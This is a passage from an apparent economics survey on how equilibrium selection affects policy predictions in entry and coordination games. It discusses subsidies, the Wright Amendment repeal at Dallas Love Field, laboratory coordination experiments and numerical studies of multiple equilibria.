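where a prime marks the effect of a slightly larger subsidy. An analysis that ignores selection omits the last term.

Suppose, for example, that the bad equilibrium is worth 3 to each player, that a subsidy b leads to the good one with probability 0.4 + 0.2b, and that the taxes that fund the subsidy reduce the value of the good equilibrium from 4 to 4 − 0.1b².

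| Subsidy | Probability of the good equilibrium | Value of the good equilibrium | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| 1.3 | 0.66 | 3.83 | **3.55** |
| Just above 3 | 1 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

A government sure that players would reach the good equilibrium would offer no subsidy. When the government takes selection into account, the best subsidy is about 1.3. A subsidy large enough to remove the bad equilibrium is worse than none. In one of the simulations, the best subsidy was larger than the best one for either equilibrium alone, so any subsidy between those two would have been too small.

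In *Aggregate Demand Management with Multiple Equilibria*, Ennis and Keister (2003) study a tax on trade that pays for public services. The best tax depends on whether equilibrium selection responds to policy. If a sunspot selects the good equilibrium with a fixed probability, the best tax is the same as if that equilibrium were certain. If players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, the best tax is lower, because a higher tax makes it riskier to produce goods for sale.

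These models provide only limited support for the claim that policy changes the selection rule. In them, policy affects selection by changing payoffs, so a single rule that depends on payoffs could describe selection under every policy. The models also assume that the government sets its policy once, before learning begins. Ennis and Keister acknowledge that a later policy change could make beliefs jump and restart learning, and they leave that problem to future work. But researchers who use data from before a policy to predict what happens after it usually face this problem.

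### Policies that leave only one equilibrium

A government that can't predict which equilibrium will be selected may be able to make the selection irrelevant. Christiano and Takahashi use the term "implementation problem" for the task of ensuring a good equilibrium and ruling out bad ones. Their classic example is deposit insurance, which leaves depositors with no reason to join a run because they know their money is safe.

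In the investment game, the government wants to remove the equilibrium in which both players stay out. It has at least three ways to do so:

| Policy | Cost when both players invest |
|---|---|
| Pay each player 3.01 for investing | 6.02 |
| Pay only player 1 for investing | 3.01 |
| Promise player 1 a payment of 3.01 if it invests and player 2 does not | 0 |

The second policy works because player 1 now earns more by investing than by staying out, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 knows this, so it invests too, which earns it 4 rather than 3. Under the third policy, player 1 gets 4 from investing if player 2 also invests and 3.01 if not, so it again invests in either case. Player 2 then invests too, and the government never has to pay. Predicting the outcome of any of these policies requires no selection rule.

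The guarantee is cheap only if the government has the payoffs right. If staying out really pays 3.2, a promise of 3.01 leaves both equilibria in place. Player 1 must also trust the promise, and player 2 must know that player 1 trusts it. If player 2 sometimes fails to invest for an unrelated reason, the government has to pay.

Some unwanted equilibria are also hard to remove with the usual tools. In a standard model of monetary policy, Mendo (2024) finds that fears of volatility can be self-fulfilling in recessions, and that no conventional interest-rate rule can eliminate these fears, though a suitable fiscal policy can.

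### Signs that a researcher could observe

A theory in which a policy can change selection in any way predicts nothing beyond the wide bounds for an unrestricted rule. But most of the specific ways a policy might change selection would leave evidence.

| How the policy affects selection | What a researcher should see |
|---|---|
| It creates a new equilibrium | Outcomes that never occurred at that payoff state before |
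| It breaks a precedent | Changes only where the policy interrupted past practice |
| Its announcement coordinates players | A shift on the date of the announcement, including among players whose payoffs stay the same |
| It reveals what the government knows | A response to a policy the government chose, but none to the same policy if it was automatic |
| Players foresaw it | A shift when the plan became known, before the policy began |
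| It disturbs unrecorded history | Differences between old and new markets with the same payoffs |

Suppose a subsidy for firm 1 applies only in the north, and the government announces it nationally. In southern towns where the payoff state is (0.4, 0.4), the two firms have always split the market evenly. If firm 1's share there rises to 70% in the week of the announcement while payoffs stay the same, the selection rule has changed. If its share rises only in the north, the higher payoffs there could be the cause.

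Morris and Shin suggest a related test for cases where a researcher can later measure both the true state of the economy and the public news people had at the time. If people use public news to judge what others believe, the news should affect outcomes more than its information about the economy would justify. Such an effect would not show that there were several equilibria, because Morris and Shin derive the prediction from a model with only one.

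Unrecorded history is the hardest to detect, because the researcher must know which markets are old. If the sunspot is an announcement that occurs only once, the researcher may be able to show afterwards that it changed selection, but could not have predicted from the earlier data which equilibrium it would favour.

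## Evidence on whether selection carries over after a change

Data from before a policy can show how players have chosen among equilibria, but not whether they will go on choosing in the same way. Take markets at (0.4, 0.4), where either firm could be the sole entrant, and let z equal 0 before a new law and 1 after it. Here are two possible selection rules:

Rule A: e(g₁ | w, z) = 0.5

Rule B: e(g₁ | w, z) = 0.5 + 0.3z

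Under both rules, firm 1 wins 50% of these markets before the law. After the law, it wins 50% under rule A and 80% under rule B. Suppose a researcher initially believes that rule A is three times as likely as rule B. In every market on record z is 0, so the two rules give the same probability to any data the researcher could collect, and even a million markets would leave rule A three times as likely.

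Anyone can build such a pair for any policy that is new to the data. Past policies help only by analogy. If selection stayed the same through nine tax reforms, we can reasonably expect it to stay the same through a tenth, but only if the tenth resembles the others in whatever matters for coordination.

### The before-and-after test

Data from both periods can separate the two rules. Under invariance and the other conditions of Canen and Song's theorem, the reduced form is the same before and after the policy at every payoff state that occurs in both periods:

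P₀(y | w) = P₁(y | w).

The average outcome at each shared value of the observed part, x, should match too, provided that the unobserved part is independent of x and has the same distribution in both periods:

m₀(x) = m₁(x).

The test compares behaviour in the same payoff state before and after the policy, not behaviour in the same market. In the earlier example of tax breaks, firm 1 entered 40% of towns with no tax break and 50% of towns with a break of 0.1, and the policy raised every break by 0.1. The towns that had no break before the policy now have a break of 0.1, so if selection is invariant, firm 1 should enter 50% of them. If it still entered only 40%, that would count against invariance, even though its behaviour there had not changed.

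With 200 towns at this state before the policy and 300 after it, the difference between the two entry rates has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. An entry rate of 53% after the policy would be consistent with invariance, while 65% would be more than three standard errors from the pre-policy rate.

A large change in selection can be hard to detect if few markets are contested. With the payoffs of pair A, 10% of markets are contested, so switching from a fair coin toss to always selecting firm 1 raises the share of markets in which firm 1 is alone from 35% to 40%. A researcher would need about 1,500 markets in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level. If the two periods look the same, the sample may therefore just be too small to show a change.

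### Other causes of a mismatch

A mismatch does not prove that selection changed, because the average outcome at x also depends on how x affects payoffs and on the distribution of everything unobserved. For example, costs may have fallen, or a recession may have reduced demand in ways the data do not record.

Suppose the share of markets with firm 1 alone rises from 35% to 40%, starting from pair A with a fair coin. Either of these changes could be responsible:

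| Outcome | Before | Selection becomes "always firm 1" | Firm 1's profit rises by 0.1 in every market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither enters | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Both enter | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Firm 1 alone | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| Firm 2 alone | 44% | 39% | 37% |

The first two rows help distinguish the explanations. With pure equilibria, selection does not affect how many firms enter, so if the shares in these rows change at the same x, something other than selection has changed. Selection may have changed too.

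The reverse inference is weaker. Suppose the same fair coin still selects the equilibrium, but firm 1's profits rise a little, firm 2's fall, and the costs of competition shift. For some sizes of these changes, the shares of empty and two-firm markets stay at 6% and 15% while firm 1's share rises to 40%. To rule this out, the researcher needs separate evidence on profits.

Markets that the policy did not affect provide another check, but not a decisive one. If firm 1's share also rises in those markets, the cause may be a general change in costs or demand, or a national announcement that changed selection everywhere.

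### Flights from Dallas Love Field

Canen and Song compare predictions with outcomes for a real change in the law, the repeal of the Wright Amendment. The 1979 amendment restricted flights from Love Field, the airport close to the centre of Dallas, to encourage use of the newer Dallas Fort Worth Airport. In the early 2000s, airlines could fly from Love Field only to other cities in Texas and some neighbouring states. The full repeal took effect in 2014.

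Ciliberto and Tamer had already used their airline model, which leaves selection unrestricted, to predict the effect of a repeal. For each airline, they published the largest rise in the upper bound on the probability of any one combination of airlines that includes it, so the figure is only a rough ceiling on that airline's total entry.

Canen and Song used the same pre-repeal data but held selection fixed, so they could predict from observed entry without estimating payoffs. The data cover 2,742 markets, each a pair of airports, and the amendment applied to 81 of them. For each airline, they estimated how entry depended on the amendment and on eight other characteristics, such as distance, local income and the airlines' presence at the two airports. They then predicted entry in the 81 markets with the amendment removed. One version of the prediction assumes a linear relationship, and the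 other is nonparametric, averaging over similar markets.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of the 81 markets that each airline served, with standard errors in brackets. The last column compares 2015 with the original data.

| Airline | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Canen and Song, linear | Canen and Song, nonparametric | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 46.3 | −3.0 (3.7) | 12.8 (3.6) | −4 |
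| Delta | 49.9 | −2.3 (4.3) | 17.4 (3.9) | 46 |
| Southwest | 47.4 | 50.8 (3.7) | 45.1 (5.6) | 47.1 |
| United | 14.7 | −0.9 (3.1) | 4.3 (1.6) | 0 |

Both predictions for Southwest are within about one standard error of the outcome, much closer than a simple comparison of markets would have come. In the original data, the share of markets Southwest served was only about 10 percentage points higher among unrestricted markets than among restricted ones. Canen and Song's adjustment for market characteristics raised the prediction to between 45 and 51 points.

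The results for American and United are less clear. The linear predictions are close to the outcomes, but the nonparametric ones are too high by 17 points for American and 4 for United. Canen and Song say that both versions capture the two airlines' "negligible entry", but the nonparametric prediction for American is 12.8 points, which seems too large to call negligible. The nonparametric version is more consistent with the theory, because an entry game does not imply that entry rates are linear in market characteristics.

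Ciliberto and Tamer's maxima are consistent with all four outcomes, but they are little help in predicting which airlines would enter. For American, the maximum allows anything up to 46 points, and American's share fell. Canen and Song consider a range from zero to about 50 points too wide for policy analysis.

A forecast of no change would have missed by 24 points on average across the four airlines, while both of Canen and Song's versions missed by about 13. Almost all of the improvement comes from Southwest. For Delta, the linear version did slightly worse than a forecast of no change.

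### Why Delta's entry does not settle the question

Delta's share of the 81 markets rose by 46 percentage points, or about 37 markets. The nonparametric prediction was an increase of 14 markets, and the linear prediction was a small decline. Even the closer prediction is more than seven standard errors from the outcome, so sampling error does not plausibly explain the gap.

Canen and Song suggest two causes. First, Delta changed between 2008 and 2014, most notably by acquiring Northwest Airlines in a merger completed in 2010. A larger network can make the same route more profitable, so Delta's payoffs in 2015 may have differed from those of an airline with the same recorded characteristics in the earlier data. Second, the merger removed a potential competitor, and their theorem does not generally cover changes in the set of players.

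The other possible cause is how the data define a market. Delta flew from Love Field only to Atlanta, but passengers could connect there to many other cities, and the data count each of those connections as a separate market. One decision to fly to Atlanta could therefore appear as entry into dozens of markets. If so, the 81 markets contain far fewer than 81 independent decisions, and the error for Delta may come from a single choice that the model failed to predict.

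The repeal also came with a cut in the number of gates at Love Field, which may have kept airlines from entering even profitable routes. American's 2013 settlement with the Justice Department over its merger with US Airways also required it to give up two gates there. American's absence may therefore be a result of the settlement rather than evidence that the linear prediction was accurate.

A change in selection is still possible. Canen and Song say it is broadly consistent with multiple equilibria that Southwest and Delta entered often while American and United stayed out. Perhaps many of these markets had room for one more large airline besides Southwest, and Delta took the place that American usually took elsewhere. American and United together entered 21 points less than the nonparametric predictions, and Delta entered 29 points more, so a swap could explain much of the error. But American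 and United together did not fall short of the linear predictions, so a swap could explain almost none of the error there.

Showing that selection changed would require evidence that payoffs at the shared states stayed the same, which the merger makes doubtful. Nobody has ruled out a change in selection either, since that would require explaining Delta's entry fully by other causes. The other 2,661 markets could help, but Canen and Song report the comparison only for the 81, although they collected 2015 data for the others too. If Delta also expanded on similar routes that the amendment never restricted, a change in Delta would be the likelier explanation. If it expanded only at Love Field, the cause would probably be local, such as the gates, the connections through Atlanta or a different equilibrium.

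### How long play takes to settle

The 2015 figures cover the first full year after the repeal, when firms may not yet have reached an equilibrium. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) followed a new British electricity market for six years and found that it took three and a half to four years to settle.

The market is for frequency response, which lets the grid operator quickly adjust a generator's output when supply and demand do not balance. Generators had to provide it at a fixed price until November 2005, when they were allowed to set their own prices through monthly bids. The firms knew their costs, but not how rivals would bid or how strongly the operator would respond to price.

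| Period | Average price per megawatt hour | Typical size of a bid change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from £3.1 to £7.2 | £1 to £3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to £4.8 | About £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | Stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 | About £0.5 |

Demand, fuel prices and the set of active power stations were fairly stable until the middle of 2009, so they do not explain the rise and fall. The firms seem to have been learning. Some tried different bids for identical generators, and others followed a rival or left their bids unchanged for months. Drax, the largest firm in this market, raised its bid for two months at the end of 2007, saw that nobody followed, and lowered it again.

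Doraszelski and colleagues compared learning models with a Nash equilibrium in which every firm knows demand and its rivals' bids. In the second period, the equilibrium's predictions of the monthly price were wrong by £0.53 on average, compared with £0.28 for a model in which firms respond to their rivals' latest bids and gradually learn how sensitive demand is to price. In the third period, the errors were £0.17 for the equilibrium and £0.15 for the learning model. The equilibrium did well in the third period partly because the study estimated costs by assuming that bids in that period were right on average. But bids stayed close to equilibrium even though market conditions changed more in that period than before.

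A period of adjustment can distort the before-and-after test. A researcher who measured the price in February 2007 would have found it 50% higher than it was by the middle of 2009. If the researcher treated that price as an equilibrium outcome, they might have concluded that the firms had settled on a high-price equilibrium, although the firms were still adjusting. Canen and Song's condition concerns equilibrium play, so data from a period of adjustment cannot confirm or refute it.

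Firms may have adjusted slowly partly because mistakes cost them little. In *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, Pakes (2018) reports that firms earned on average only 3.5% less than they could have with full knowledge of demand and their rivals' bids. Mistakes about entry can cost much more. In the game at (0.4, 0.4), two firms that both enter lose 0.6 each, so they have a stronger reason to settle quickly which of them will stay.

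The study does not test invariance, because there were no bids before November 2005 to compare with the later ones and the study does not establish that the market had more than one equilibrium. Pakes suggests that a realistic model of adjustment might indicate which equilibria are more likely. If so, selection has more opportunity to change after a policy that sets off years of learning than after one that firms can respond to at once.

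### The same payoffs after a different history

Laboratory experiments avoid the main difficulty of the airline comparison. The experimenter sets the payoffs and can change them, then restore them exactly. If players then behave differently than they did before the change, a hidden change in costs cannot be the reason.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment of this kind in 1990. In groups of 14 to 16, students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

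0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, since choosing more than the others costs money and choosing less lowers the group's minimum. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

In the first round, 31% of the 107 players chose an effort of 7 and 2% chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort chosen in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players chose it. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort for five rounds in six of the seven groups. By the end of those rounds, 96% of these players chose 7. When the original payoffs returned, 25% chose 7 in the first round and 37% chose 1. Four rounds later, 84% chose 1.

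The same payoffs therefore led to the same equilibrium despite a different history, which supports invariance in this game. The period of high effort affected only the first few choices afterward, so anyone who hoped that a temporary subsidy would teach players to coordinate would have been wrong here.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper found the opposite in 2006. Their groups had four members, who played the employees of a firm for 30 rounds. Each chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

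200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the group),

where B is a bonus rate. In the first ten rounds B was 6. If all four chose 40, each earned 240, compared with 200 if all chose 0, but an employee who worked 40 hours while a colleague did nothing earned zero. Most groups fell to low effort.

The experimenters then raised the bonus rate, B, to as much as 14. For a player who expects either that all the others will choose 40 or that at least one will choose 0, choosing 40 is worthwhile if the probability that they all choose 40 is at least 5/B.

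| Bonus rate | Probability needed to make high effort worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.36 |

After Brandts and Cooper raised the bonus, effort rose, but large increases worked no better than small ones. When they later cut the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there, even though groups that had known only weak incentives had low effort. Selection in these groups therefore depended on history, contrary to a rule based on payoffs alone.

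Group size is one likely reason for the different results. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose high effort with probability 0.95. With three others, the chance that they all do so is 0.86, just above the 0.83 required even at the lowest bonus. With 14 others, it is 0.49, just below the 0.5 that a player choosing between efforts of 7 and 1 needs in Van Huyck and colleagues' game. Van Huyck and colleagues also found that most pairs of players who stayed together reached an effort of 7, which fits this explanation.

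But small groups do not always keep their gains. In a 2007 experiment, John Hamman, Scott Rick and Roberto Weber let groups fall to low effort and then introduced temporary flat rewards or penalties. Coordination improved while the incentives were in place, but the groups tended to return to low effort afterward. The kind of incentive and the way it ends may matter as much as the number of players, and these experiments do not show which matters most.

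### Public information and announcements

A policy can also change what players know. In 2004 Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels published a laboratory test of global games, in which private information about payoffs can leave only one equilibrium. In each session, 15 people repeatedly chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid Y only if enough of them chose it. In some sessions, the experimenters announced Y to everyone. In others, each person saw a private estimate of Y that could be wrong by up to 10.

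In one version, the safe option paid 20 and the risky option paid Y if at least 12 − 0.15Y people chose it. If Y was 40, six people had to choose it. Payoff dominance predicts that everyone will switch to the risky option once Y exceeds 20. The global game predicts a switch at about 33, under the shortcut assumption that each player treats every possible number of others choosing the risky option as equally likely.

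People behaved only slightly differently with public and private information, although theory suggests a sharp contrast. With public information, they typically switched at values between the global-game prediction and the payoff-dominant one. With private information, they switched closer to the global-game prediction. Their behaviour was about equally predictable in both cases and responded to payoff changes in the direction the global game predicts.

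With similar payoffs, a change in information moved selection only a little. That is reassuring for researchers who worry that publishing a statistic will make behaviour unpredictable. But Heinemann and colleagues did not return to an earlier game after a different history of play, so their results do not show whether an interruption changes selection.

In 2005, John Duffy and Eric Fisher studied sunspots in experimental markets with two equilibria, one with prices near 100 and one with prices near 200. The traders' values and costs depended on which price level prevailed, so each level was self-fulfilling. Before trading, the experimenters made a random public announcement that the forecast was "high" or "low".

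The announcement affected payoffs only through the traders' expectations, yet in some markets it determined the price. It did so reliably when traders submitted bids without seeing each other's and all trades took place at once, but less reliably when they could watch offers arrive one by one. Early offers then gave them something better than the announcement to coordinate on. The wording also mattered, since "sunshine" and "rain" did not coordinate trade the way "high" and "low" did.

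Players therefore selected different equilibria after different announcements, even though the payoffs were the same. This shows that a policy announcement can coordinate players in practice as well as in theory, but only if they agree on what it means. A minister who names the firm that should enter is more likely to change the selection than one who announces a technical change in depreciation rules.

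### First choices in 1,500 games

These experiments use a few games, chosen because they have several equilibria. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, randomly sampled 1,500 games from the 883,320 they had designed, and had 4,500 people each play one. Each game is a variation on one in which each player requests an amount of money and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. The games range from cooperative to zero-sum, and many have a dominant strategy.

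The main aim was to test simulated players, built by instructing a language model to reason about opponents to different depths. On average, they assigned people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as a symmetric Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think.

The comparison also bears on Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which treats identical players alike. When a game between identical players has only one symmetric equilibrium, the theory makes the same prediction as Manning and Horton's benchmark. The result suggests that such a theory is a mediocre guide to first choices. It does not show whether the theory selected the wrong equilibrium or people did not play an equilibrium at all. Each person also played only once, so nobody had the chance to learn.

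### From students to markets

The British electricity firms settled no faster than students in the laboratory, counting decisions rather than months. They needed about 42 to 48 monthly rounds of bids, while the groups in Brandts and Cooper's experiment played 30 rounds in all. This weakens the obvious objection to laboratory evidence, which is that students play for small sums, while firms such as airlines employ specialists and can lose millions by misjudging a rival. Professional players may give a market little attention until they know it is worth the effort. Drax, for example, hired a trader for this market only in 2006, after it had opened, and its revenue there more than tripled within a year.

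A more serious difference is how often the game is repeated. A laboratory group plays the same game many times in an hour and usually sees the result at once. An airline may review a route once or twice a year, while fuel prices and competitors change. Laboratory groups therefore have far more chances to move from one equilibrium to another before anything else changes. In a real market, a precedent could last for years only because nobody has tested it.

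The effort games also differ from the entry game in what players want. In the effort games, everyone prefers the same equilibrium but may not trust the others to play it, while in the entry game each firm wants to be the one that enters. A temporary subsidy to firm 1 might establish it in the market and keep firm 2 out even after the subsidy ends. That would resemble the lasting effect that Brandts and Cooper found, but the reason would be different, and none of these experiments tested it.

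Laboratory results are best suited to testing general claims. Brandts and Cooper's results refute the claim that the same payoffs always produce the same selection, regardless of who plays. Van Huyck and colleagues' results refute the opposite claim, that a group always stays in a better equilibrium after a successful spell there. Neither experiment shows how likely selection is to change in a particular industry. Researchers would need many policy changes like the repeal of the Wright Amendment to estimate that, with better records of payoffs and enough time for play to settle.

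## How much the selection assumption changes a prediction

A wrong assumption about selection affects a prediction only in markets with several equilibria, and only for outcomes that differ between them. A short calculation gives the size of the error for the entry game with pure equilibria.

### The size of the error

Let M be the probability that a market is contested after the policy, and let s be the average probability that the selection rule picks firm 1 in those markets. Let B be the probability that a market has only one equilibrium and firm 1 enters in it. Then

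P(firm 1 enters) = B + M × s.

Suppose a researcher assumes the value s₀ when the true value is s₁. B is the same in both cases, so subtracting one prediction from the other leaves

Error = M × (s₁ − s₀).

If 10% of markets are contested and the selection rule changes from a fair coin to "always firm 1", the researcher underestimates firm 1's entry rate by 0.10 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, or five percentage points, and overestimates firm 2's by the same amount. The errors cancel in the total number of entrants, because a contested market has exactly one entrant in either equilibrium.

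They no longer cancel if firms also play the mixed equilibrium. At (0.4, 0.4), each firm enters with probability 0.4 in the mixed equilibrium, so the average number of entrants is 0.8. If all the contested markets were at that payoff state and switched from pure equilibria to the mixed one, the average number of entrants across all markets would fall by 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02.

For other outcomes, the error also depends on how far apart the equilibria are. If an outcome is worth h₁ when firm 1 is the sole entrant and h₂ when firm 2 is, then

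Error = M × (s₁ − s₀) × (h₁ − h₂).

For example, if firm 1 would charge 10 and firm 2 would charge 12, the same change in selection lowers the average price by 0.10 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10. If the price gap varies between contested markets, the researcher has to average the product of the change in selection and the gap. A researcher who knows the payoffs can calculate M and often the gap between the equilibria. Only the change in selection is then unknown, and since it can't exceed one, the error can't exceed M times the gap.

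The average error can be small even when local errors are larger. Suppose the north and south have equally many markets, 10% of the markets in each are contested, and the policy leads firm 1 to win all the contested markets in the north and none in the south. If the researcher assumed that a fair coin decides each contested market, the national prediction is exactly right, but each regional prediction is off by five percentage points.

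### Simulations in which invariance fails

Canen and Song's predictions from observed behaviour require the selection rule to stay fixed. To see what happens when it changes, they simulated 200,000 plays of a two-firm entry game. A firm that enters earns βX + ε, minus 1 if its rival also enters. X is a recorded characteristic between −2 and 2, and ε is a standard normal shock that both firms see but the researcher does not. Before the policy, a fair coin selects the equilibrium in contested markets.

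In one exercise the policy leaves payoffs alone and only the selection rule changes, so any error comes from selection. The formula gives the following errors in firm 1's predicted entry rate for their design:

| Probability of selecting firm 1 and firm 2 after the policy | β = 0.5 (10% of markets contested) | β = 2 (3% contested) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10/90 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
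| 100/0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A larger β spreads profits out, so fewer markets are contested, meaning that either firm could be the sole entrant. Canen and Song report that errors stayed under 0.03 when the violation was mild and the multiplicity region was small. Errors this small follow almost directly from the design. Even if X had no effect on profit, only about 12% of markets would be contested, and changing the selection rule to 70/30 would produce an error of about 0.02. Predictions for industries with more contested markets could have larger errors.

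In another exercise, the policy adds the same amount to both firms' X and the selection rule changes to 100/0. Some markets then leave the support, so the prediction is a range. The true entry rate fell outside this range mainly when the policy was small, and often came back inside as the policy grew. The error from selection was still there in those cases, but the range had become wide enough to cover it, because it allows any behaviour in markets outside the support. By my calculation from the paper's design, adding 0.5 to X takes about 9% of markets out of the support, and adding 1 takes about 25%.

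This complicates the argument that invariance is safest for small policies. A small policy may well be less likely to change selection than a large one, but if it does, the range is too narrow to contain the result.

### A search through 100 million industries

How often a model has several equilibria, and how much they differ, depends on the industry. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, 2026) examines both questions in a model of two firms that can repeatedly enter and leave a market. Each firm can enter or leave only at random moments, so the two never move at the same time. A firm pays to enter, receives a scrap value when it leaves, and earns less profit while its rival is active. The firms are identical except for private shocks that arrive with each decision.

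Blevins and Jeong tried 100 million combinations of profits, costs, patience and decision frequency. For each one, they ran a numerical solver from at least 5,000 starting points and recorded every Markov perfect equilibrium it found. This search can miss equilibria, but it found only one in 96.69% of cases, three in 3.30%, and five or seven in nearly all the rest.

The range of values they searched includes many implausible industries, so the 3.3% is not an estimate of how common multiplicity is in practice. The share rises to 16% among industries where one firm can make a profit but two can't, firms discount the future by at most 5% a year, and firms reconsider their decisions at least once every ten years on average.

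High entry costs and low scrap values also make several equilibria more likely. A firm that has paid a lot to enter and would recover little by leaving is likely to stay, which gives its rival a reason to keep out. Multiple equilibria are most common when firms can move moderately often, because firms that rarely get a chance to move hardly respond to each other, and if they can move all the time, a firm's presence in the market today is a poor predictor of its presence tomorrow.

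### Market structure and the identity of the firm

In 99.49% of the cases with several equilibria, there were three, two stable and one unstable. An equilibrium is stable if the solver returns to it after starting nearby and repeatedly updating the firms' valuations. In the unstable equilibrium, the firms behave alike. In each stable one, one firm is usually in the market and the other is usually out, and the two equilibria differ only in which firm has which role.

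Suppose, for example, that over the long run the market spends its time as follows:

| State of the market | Stable equilibrium favouring firm 1 | Stable equilibrium favouring firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm active | 2% | 2% |
| Firm 1 alone | 85% | 5% |
| Firm 2 alone | 5% | 85% |
| Both active | 8% | 8% |

The market has one firm 90% of the time in either equilibrium, so a regulator interested only in the number of firms doesn't need to know which equilibrium will occur. But firm 1 is active 93% of the time in one equilibrium and 13% in the other.

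Whenever Blevins and Jeong found exactly two stable equilibria, the share of time with two active firms was the same in both, but firm 1's share of time in the market differed by a median of 0.81. If one market in ten had equilibria this far apart, switching from a fair coin toss between them to always selecting the equilibrium that favours firm 1 would raise firm 1's average share of time in the market by 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.81, or about four percentage points.

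Including the unstable equilibrium makes market structure less certain. The share of time with two active firms then differs by 0.128 between equilibria in the median case. A researcher who ignores this difference assumes that real firms would not stay in the unstable equilibrium. This assumption seems reasonable, but the definition of stability describes a numerical procedure, not how firms learn.

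The exact agreement on market structure depends on the firms being identical. If firm 1 had lower costs or deterred its rival less, the two stable equilibria would no longer be mirror images and could differ in prices, total profits and the number of active firms. Blevins and Jeong acknowledge this. In Lee and Pakes's bank merger, the banks did differ and the equilibria were still close together, but they may not be in other industries.

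### Subsidising entry

Blevins and Jeong then introduced an entry subsidy in 10,000 of the cases with several equilibria. They assumed the researcher knows all the payoffs and knows that the market begins in the stable equilibrium favouring firm 1. The subsidies are in the same units as the firms' private shocks.

| Subsidy | Cases that still have several equilibria | Median gap between stable equilibria: time with two active firms | Median gap between stable equilibria: time firm 1 is active |
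|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 53% | 0 | 0.80 |

The subsidy removes some of the multiplicity of equilibria because lower entry costs make a firm's current position less of a commitment. Where several equilibria remain, the subsidy does almost nothing to determine which firm will serve the market.

The gap of 0.80 is a worst case, because it compares a prediction in which firm 1 keeps its position with one in which firm 2 takes over. A modest subsidy available to both firms gives them no obvious reason to swap. A researcher who accepts Aguirregabiria's assumption that selection does not jump would predict that firm 1 stays, as long as its equilibrium still exists. The gap is more worrying for a new market, where neither firm has a position to keep.

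Sometimes a researcher can show that there is only one equilibrium. For example, Blevins and Jeong prove that the equilibrium is unique if firms recover their whole entry cost when they leave, each firm reconsiders once a year on average, and competition lowers annual profit by less than 3.68 units. The proof assumes the usual logit distribution for the shocks and holds however patient the firms are. In 9,090 of their cases, a positive subsidy could make entry costs fully recoverable. Their general version of this condition guaranteed a unique equilibrium in 61% of those cases, and the numerical search found only one in 78%.

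### Selection by software

A researcher can also make a selection assumption without noticing. Blevins and Jeong generated 500 data sets from one of the stable equilibria and estimated the payoffs with a standard method that solves for a single equilibrium at each trial value. The solver started from the same values for each firm, so it could only reach the equilibrium in which the firms behave alike, which was the unstable one. The method therefore used the wrong equilibrium in all 500 data sets, and its estimates of monopoly profit averaged 1.1 when the true value was 2.

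A two-step method that starts from the observed frequencies of entry and exit found the right equilibrium in 99.6% of the data sets, with an average error in monopoly profit of 0.02. The same default starting point could mislead a researcher who has the right payoffs and wants to predict the effect of a policy, because the solver would return one equilibrium with no sign that two others exist.

### Choosing one number from a range

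A government may need a single forecast even when the model gives a range. Jun and Pinkse (2020), in *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games*, derive the sharp range of predictions and compare four ways of choosing a point within it.

The simplest single prediction is the midpoint of the range. If firm 1 could be alone in anything from 40% to 50% of markets, the midpoint is 45%. Choosing the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error, but the midpoints for mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to more than 1. Suppose any one of three firms could be the sole entrant in a contested market. Each firm's probability lies between 0 and 1, so each midpoint is 0.5, and the three add up to 1.5.

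Maximum entropy instead chooses the most even distribution that satisfies the known restrictions. In this example it gives each firm a probability of 1/3. It treats outcomes as equally likely unless something in the model or data distinguishes them, so the answer can depend on how the researcher groups the outcomes. With two categories, "firm 1" and "another firm", firm 1's probability would be 1/2.

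Another method places a prior based on the Dirichlet distribution over the unknown probabilities. The researcher then has to defend the prior, which the data can't fully check. The fourth combines a minmax method, which guards against the worst case, with a constraint on entropy. Jun and Pinkse conclude that maximum entropy is "the least of several evils". An even split is a convenient default, but it would be a poor forecast in an industry where the incumbent always wins.

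### Preferring predictions that are less sensitive

Canen and Song (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, narrow the range differently. When several sets of payoff parameters fit the data equally well, their refinement keeps only those whose predictions depend less on selection.

They divide the parameters into those of direct interest, such as the effect of competition, and "nuisance" parameters, such as the effect of population on profit. For each possible value of the parameters of interest, they keep the nuisance values whose predictions change least when the selection rule changes slightly.

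In the entry game, this means making the multiplicity region as small as possible after the policy. If a fair coin selects the equilibrium, firm 1's average entry in a contested market is 1/2, and its actual entry of 0 or 1 always differs from this average by 1/2. In other markets, selection makes no difference. The average squared difference across all markets is therefore M/4, and Canen and Song prove that the prediction's sensitivity is the square root of this number. The prediction is therefore least sensitive at the nuisance values with the smallest M.

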